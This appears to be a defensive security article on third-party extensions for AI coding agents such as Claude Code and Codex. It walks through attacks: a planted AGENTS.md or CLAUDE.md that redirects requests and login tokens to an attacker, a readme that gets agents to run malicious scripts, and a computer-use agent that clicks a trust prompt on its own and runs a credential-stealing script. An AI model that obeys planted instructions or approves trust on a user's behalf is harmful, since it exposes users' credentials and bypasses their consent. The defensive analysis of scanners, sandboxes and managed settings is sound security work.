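For Claude Code, Forever Security's researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md file, in which they presented a settings change as routine company configuration. The change sent Claude Code's requests, along with the user's login token, to the researchers' server. According to KIberblick, the researchers then used a captured token to access Anthropic's service as that user.

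This had the same effect as CVE-2026-21852, but Anthropic's fix for that flaw couldn't prevent it. The fix delays requests until the user agrees to trust the project, but here the agent changed the address while it was working.

The attack worked in about half of the attempts. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* reports that the researchers could run code that often, while KIberblick and Markovic report that Claude saved the changed setting that often. The second account seems more likely, because Markovic quotes the researchers on that step. Running code within the same session worked in about a fifth of attempts.

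It is also unclear what stopped the other half. KIberblick credits the approval prompt, but Markovic reports that Claude itself also often refuses such changes. If the prompt was the main reason those attempts failed, the attack might succeed more often against users who approve nearly everything.

The researchers fooled Claude Code much less often than Codex, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests used different files with different goals. The file given to Codex came from a real attacker and installed a package.

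Forever Security also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. Those customers are companies, and one employee may be enough for a company to count, so the share of individual developers who do this could be much smaller. KIberblick notes that Claude Code also reads AGENTS.md files in the folders above the one where it starts, so a file planted in Downloads could also affect a project unpacked there.

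### Is there nothing to patch?

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* reports that neither vendor commented on the research. Both vendors advise users to start agents in the project's directory.

The argument is right about reading the file, but it understates the vendors' responsibility for what happened next. A harness can follow a project's coding conventions without letting the project's instructions add a server to every future session. It could also treat Downloads differently from a project folder, since browsers save files there from any website the user visits.

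The vendors' advice is easy to follow, but it will sometimes fail because it depends on everyone remembering where to start the agent. Many people open one in Downloads to sort the folder or work on a file they have just received.

### Does trusting a project mean accepting its contents?

A vendor could reply that users who trust a project have accepted whatever it contains. Anthropic took a similar view of the flaw in its Hookify plugin. This position is often reasonable, because when a developer asks an agent to run a project's tests, a malicious author could have put the attack in the tests instead of in a hook.

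People often open a project to find out whether they should trust it. The Hacker News describes an attack on agents checking unfamiliar code for security problems. The project's readme recommended a script for the check, and the agents ran the attacker's program without a warning or an approval prompt. Settings files had triggered Claude Code's trust warning in earlier attacks, but this readme didn't.

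A project's contents can also change after the user agrees. If a colleague later accepts an outside contribution that adds a hook, the user's earlier agreement is poor evidence that they want it. The evidence is even weaker in the Downloads case, because the user never chose that folder's contents as a project. Trusting one folder also does not mean agreeing to a new server in every other project on the machine.

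Even when an editor shows a trust prompt at the right time, an agent may accept it without the user's agreement. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives an example with a computer-use agent, which operates programs by clicking on the screen. When VS Code displayed a prompt about whether to trust a project, the agent clicked "Yes, I trust the authors" by itself. It then followed the project's readme and ran a script that stole keys and cloud credentials.

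### What a fair trust question would show

For a "yes" to count as acceptance of a project's contents, a person has to give it before any of those contents take effect. The question would also need to show:

- which hooks and local servers can start, when they start and what they run
- any change to where the agent sends requests or credentials
- any setting that approves something on the user's behalf
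- which instruction files the model will read, including those from folders above the project
- what has changed since the user last agreed

Most of this is feasible, because the harness already has to read these settings to apply them. Users also need a way to refuse the extensions and still look at the project, as they can in VS Code's Restricted Mode. Otherwise, someone who only wants help reading unfamiliar code has to accept the project's extensions or go without the help.

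Instruction files are harder to show to users in a way that makes the risk clear. The file in the Forever Security case was 13 kilobytes long, with the harmful part near the end. Users could not have seen the danger from its name, and few would have read the whole text. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test in which fifteen people reviewed readme files, and reviewers missed the hidden instructions. Agents followed the instructions about 84% of the time when they were written as direct commands.

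A user who lets an agent read a file has therefore not agreed to everything the file might lead the agent to do. The user can reasonably accept a project's coding conventions in advance. But if those conventions lead the agent to register a new server or change where it sends a login token, the harness should ask about that separately, because the user could not have foreseen it from the earlier question.

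## Ways to limit an extension

A team can limit extensions by asking the user about each new permission, choosing which extensions people may install, restricting what extensions can access while they run, or not using them at all. Each strategy works well against some problems but barely helps with others.

### Select: reading and scanning

Selecting which extensions to install can prevent an attack completely, but only if the harmful content is already in the files and someone finds it. People are still the best judges of written instructions. Red Hat advises reviewers to look hardest at the parts readers tend to skim, such as setup sections (the Paperclip attacker used a setup guide), examples and long quoted blocks.

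Scanners can check far more extensions than people can read. A static scanner, which only reads the files, can find dangerous code that would rarely run, but it can't check a web page that the extension will fetch later. A runtime scanner runs the extension in a disposable environment and records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. It can expose a script that disguises harmful code, but only if that code runs during the test. The test also needs a realistic task, since a hook that waits for a file edit does nothing until a file is edited.

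AIR's fake Stitch skill could have passed both kinds of scan during its review, because its files were clean and the page it linked to was still genuine.

### SkillGate

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, describe a scanner that tries to make these checks cheap enough to run at every installation. The paper, from July, has "runtime" in its full title, but SkillGate is a static scanner. It reads a skill's text before the agent loads it:

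1. It compares the text with 530 patterns, such as references to files that hold cloud credentials. If nothing matches, it accepts the skill.
2. If something matches, it sends the surrounding passages to a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, instead of the whole file.
3. The model labels the skill safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence score.
4. SkillGate then allows the skill, warns the user, quarantines the skill or blocks it.

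The researchers tested SkillGate on SkillsBench, a collection of 1,500 harmless skills from public repositories and 150 malicious ones that people wrote for the benchmark. They compared it with ClawVet, which uses 54 fixed patterns, and with Cisco's SkillScanner. They also tested parts of SkillGate separately.

| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
| - | - | - |
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.1% |
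| SkillGate's patterns without the model | 90.0% | 27.1% |
| The model reading every file in full | 80.4% | 1.8% |
| ClawVet | 89.3% | 50.4% |
| SkillScanner, flagging medium severity and above | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| SkillScanner with the same model | 18.0% | 0.7% |

The patterns alone found most of the attacks but also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless skills. Adding the model removed nearly all of those false alarms, but it also wrongly cleared about 20 malicious skills that the patterns had caught. Another 15 malicious skills matched no pattern, so they were never passed to the model.

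SkillGate took about 0.8 seconds per skill on average and sent the model 77% less text than a full reading of every file. This reduction in text is its clearest advantage, since the full reading found slightly more of the attacks.

One in eleven skills in the benchmark was malicious, probably a much higher share than in most marketplaces, and about seven of every eight alerts were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but only 0.16% of skills were malicious, the lowest share among the marketplace counts, a scan of 10,000 skills would correctly flag about 12 and wrongly flag about 113. At the 1.9% that Snyk confirmed on ClawHub, it would correctly flag about 146 and wrongly flag about 111. A company that installs a few dozen skills could easily check the alerts by hand, but a large marketplace would need staff to do this.

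The detection rate is also likely to be lower against a prepared attacker. Yang and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about SkillGate and haven't studied its patterns, which are public. Some of the attacks it missed hid their text in unusual encodings. When SkillGate checks an installation, it combines only the package's Markdown files, so it could miss harmful code in a separate script.

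### Ask: a question when something changes

Asking for approval again is most useful when an update changes what an extension can do, because the team has usually finished its review by then. The clearest example is Codex, which requires users to review changed hooks.

Similarly, according to Anthropic, if a company uses Anthropic's servers to send its developers a new Claude Code hook, the hook doesn't run in an interactive session until the developer accepts it. Developers may therefore have to approve a hook from their own employer, but not one in a third-party plugin update.

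OpenAI says that Codex always requires approval for a call to an MCP tool that the server labels as destructive, even if the server also labels it as read-only. This catches mistaken calls to correctly labeled tools, but a malicious server can leave the label out.

The evidence for asking users is indirect. Anthropic's figures on rejected plans and refused commands suggest that a few well-timed questions work better than many routine ones, but they don't measure how people respond when a plugin adds a hook. Asking also interrupts users, can cause approval fatigue and delays fixes. It doesn't protect against a flaw in something the extension already had permission to do.

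### Contain: what a sandbox covers

A sandbox can limit the harm from a wrongly trusted extension, but only if the process that does the harm runs inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* distinguishes Claude Code's built-in sandbox from options that enclose the whole program.

| What runs | Built-in sandbox | Whole program in a sandbox, container or virtual machine |
| - | - | - |
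| Shell commands and the programs they start | Covered | Covered |
| Built-in file tools | Not covered; permission rules apply | Covered |
| Local MCP servers | Not covered | Covered |
| Command hooks | Not covered | Covered |
| Remote MCP servers | Not covered | Not covered, but network limits can block the connection |

The gaps in the built-in sandbox matter a great deal for extensions, because hooks and local servers are the parts that can run a stranger's code without a shell command from the model. In an ordinary installation, these parts run outside the sandbox, as Red Hat says. But if a skill tells the agent to run a script, the script starts as a shell command, and the sandbox covers it when it is on. Red Hat's statement that nothing in a plugin runs in a sandbox is therefore slightly too broad.

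Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and doesn't work directly on Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user or an administrator has set it to stop. Anthropic notes that sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer by default, including files that hold credentials. They can write only to the project folder and a few other places, and can reach only approved network addresses.

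A developer can also contain hooks and servers by starting Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is still a research preview, or inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic advises always doing one of these when the agent works without permission prompts. In the runtime, Claude Code must be able to write to its own configuration folder, so a compromised session could save a hook there that runs without any sandbox the next time the program starts. Users need to prevent this themselves, and Anthropic recommends blocking writes to the files where such a hook could be saved.

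OpenAI says the Codex sandbox limits commands that the model generates. Hooks and local MCP servers aren't commands of that kind, so a team shouldn't assume the sandbox covers them. Codex's cloud version runs in a container OpenAI manages, which keeps it away from the developer's own files.

Network limits and narrow credentials reduce what a successful attack can achieve. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Claude Code can hide a credential from sandboxed commands by giving them a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value only in requests to approved addresses. A leaked placeholder is useless to an attacker, but this protection doesn't cover hooks or local servers. A separate setting removes credentials from the environment of every program that Claude Code starts.

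Sandboxing can stop some tools from working. In the login-test repair, a test might need to connect to the database, but most database drivers can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to an approved address. Anthropic suggests running that command outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access, and approving each run.

The HookPry study provides some indirect evidence that these limits work against extensions. Attacks that needed remote control succeeded least often, which the study attributes partly to network policies and isolation.

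### Do without: Pi's choice

Pi's preference for command-line tools over MCP servers works best when a suitable tool already exists. The developer then doesn't have to install a server, and the model receives no tool descriptions from a server's author.

The same code may also be safer as a command-line tool than as a local MCP server. In Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers command-line tools, which run as shell commands, but not local MCP servers. However, Anthropic reports that several popular command-line tools, including GitHub's, may fail inside the sandbox on macOS because they can't verify secure connections. One of its suggested fixes is to run them outside the sandbox, where they have the developer's full access and their stored credentials.

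Doing without MCP also gives up its typed inputs, since the model can write almost anything on a command line.

Pi's choice doesn't remove third-party code or instructions either, because someone has to write the command-line tool and the model follows its readme. Barbaste and colleagues call Pi a "minimal-core countertrend" but also use it as an example of a runtime in which everything is an extension. A small core leaves more work for extensions. Although Pi has rejected one protocol, its users still have to decide whose skills, tools and extensions to trust.

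Mini-SWE-Agent fixes bugs without skills or MCP, but this is weak evidence that a team can do without them if its work depends on an outside service, such as an issue tracker or a customer database.

### What an organisation can enforce

A company can apply these limits to all its developers through managed settings, which override a developer's own. The table lists the main managed settings for extensions in Claude Code.

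| What to restrict | Setting | What it leaves open |
| - | - | - |
| Marketplaces | `strictKnownMarketplaces` allows only listed sources; `blockedMarketplaces` rejects listed sources before any download | Any plugin in an allowed marketplace |
| MCP servers | A `managed-mcp.json` file fixes the set of servers; `allowedMcpServers` with `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` limits users to an approved list | Servers that the editor or desktop application registers itself |
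| Hooks | `allowManagedHooksOnly` blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins | Hooks in plugins that the company itself forces on |
| Shell commands | `sandbox.enabled` turns on the built-in sandbox | Hooks and local MCP servers |

The exception for hooks comes from PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a security company's guide to these settings.

An allowlist works only if it identifies extensions reliably. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* warns that a server's name is not a security control, because a user can call any server "github". It recommends matching a remote server's address or the exact command that starts a local one. But if that command fetches a package without naming a version, the allowlist will still permit it after the package's author publishes a malicious update. If a company had approved the fake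 Postmark server this way, its developers could have received the version that copied their email.

Anthropic also reviews connectors before listing them in its directory, but it doesn't audit the security of any MCP server. A listing is a reason to consider a server, but it doesn't replace a review by the company that would use it.

Other products have similar controls. GitHub (2026) introduced the marketplace allowlist for Copilot CLI and VS Code in June as a public preview. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements that can restrict Codex's sandbox modes, approval settings, hooks and MCP servers. Codex turns on a server only if both its name and identity match an approved entry. Administrators can also set defaults, but these are a poor way to enforce security rules because, as OpenAI notes, users can change them during a session.

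Managed settings for one product don't apply to others on the same machine, and a developer with administrator rights can edit settings stored on that machine. In Claude Code, a developer can add entries to some of the company's allowlists unless the company also sets the matching lock. By default, Claude Code also ignores most managed settings outside the highest-priority source, so a company that puts its hook rules in one source and its marketplace rules in another may find that only one set applies.

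Mistakes in the settings used to be more dangerous. In August, if a managed settings file wasn't valid JSON, Claude Code ignored it and used any other settings sources. It now refuses to start. Before version 2.1.277, one invalid entry in the marketplace allowlist made Claude Code drop the whole list, so a company still running older versions could have lost the restriction through a typo.

### A team chooses an issue-tracker plugin

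Suppose a team wants a third-party plugin for its issue tracker. The plugin has a skill for writing bug reports, a local MCP server that reads and updates issues, and a hook that posts test results. The team considers three ways it could go wrong:

- The author is honest, but a flaw in the server lets the text of an issue run a command on the developer's machine.
- The plugin is malicious from the start, and its hook sends access keys to an outside address.
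- The plugin is harmless when the team reviews it, but a later update adds a hook that copies source code.

The table shows what each strategy could do when containment covers the whole agent and the network limits allow only the services the team needs.

| Strategy | Honest but flawed | Malicious from the start | Changed later |
| - | - | - | - |
| Select | A code review might find the flaw; a scanner for malicious skills probably wouldn't | Good chance, if the harm is visible in the files | Works only if the team pins the plugin and reviews each update |
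| Ask | Little help, because the attack needs no new permission | Helps if the prompt lists the hook and the user refuses it | Good chance, if the harness asks about the new hook |
| Contain | Limits what the command can reach | Blocks the outside address | Applies the same limits to the new version |
| Do without | Removes the flaw, though a replacement may have others | Prevents it | Prevents it |

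Containment and doing without the extension are the only strategies that help in all three cases, but containment has a gap here. The tracker has to be an approved destination, so a malicious hook could post stolen code there as an issue. Anthropic gives a similar warning about allowing broad domains such as github.com. The team can narrow the gap with a credential that works for only one private project. Unless the plugin brought its own credential, the hook could then post only to that project, where a thief with another account on the tracker couldn't read it.

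The team could also ask which parts of the plugin it needs. The hook saves someone from pasting in a test result, which is a small benefit given that its code runs automatically with the developer's privileges. If the tracker's own company offers a command-line tool, the team could write a short skill for it and skip the plugin. If not, the team could keep a reviewed copy of the plugin without the hook, run the whole agent in a container and give the server the narrow credential. It would then have to copy over security fixes itself, so this makes sense only if someone has time to maintain the copy.

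### When layers fail together

A team that uses several strategies expects one to catch what another misses. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of attacks will get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 20% will still get through.

Semgrep and HookPolicy, two of the scanners in the HookPry study, missed mostly the same malicious plugins because both examined the same files with fixed rules. Together they found only 21 of the 40. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 29 or 30.

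Different kinds of checks can also fail together when they depend on the same decision. In Claude Code, a user might write an allow rule so that they don't have to keep approving a familiar command. If the sandbox blocks that command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, and the same rule approves the retry, so the command runs with neither a prompt nor a sandbox. An administrator can prevent this by turning off such retries.

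The company's lock on hooks has the same weakness. It still allows hooks from plugins that the company forces on, so if the company mistakenly picks a malicious plugin, that plugin's hooks load too.

Layered limits are more useful when they cover different routes. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization* gives the example of a rule that blocks the built-in web tool. The agent could still reach a web address with a shell command, but the sandbox's network limits can stop that.

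A team can look for shared weaknesses by assuming that one layer has failed completely and checking what remains. If the issue-tracker plugin's hook runs outside any sandbox, it can reach the developer's permission rules, stored keys and local logs. It couldn't change a firewall that the developer can't edit, or get past credential limits that the tracker enforces on its own servers.
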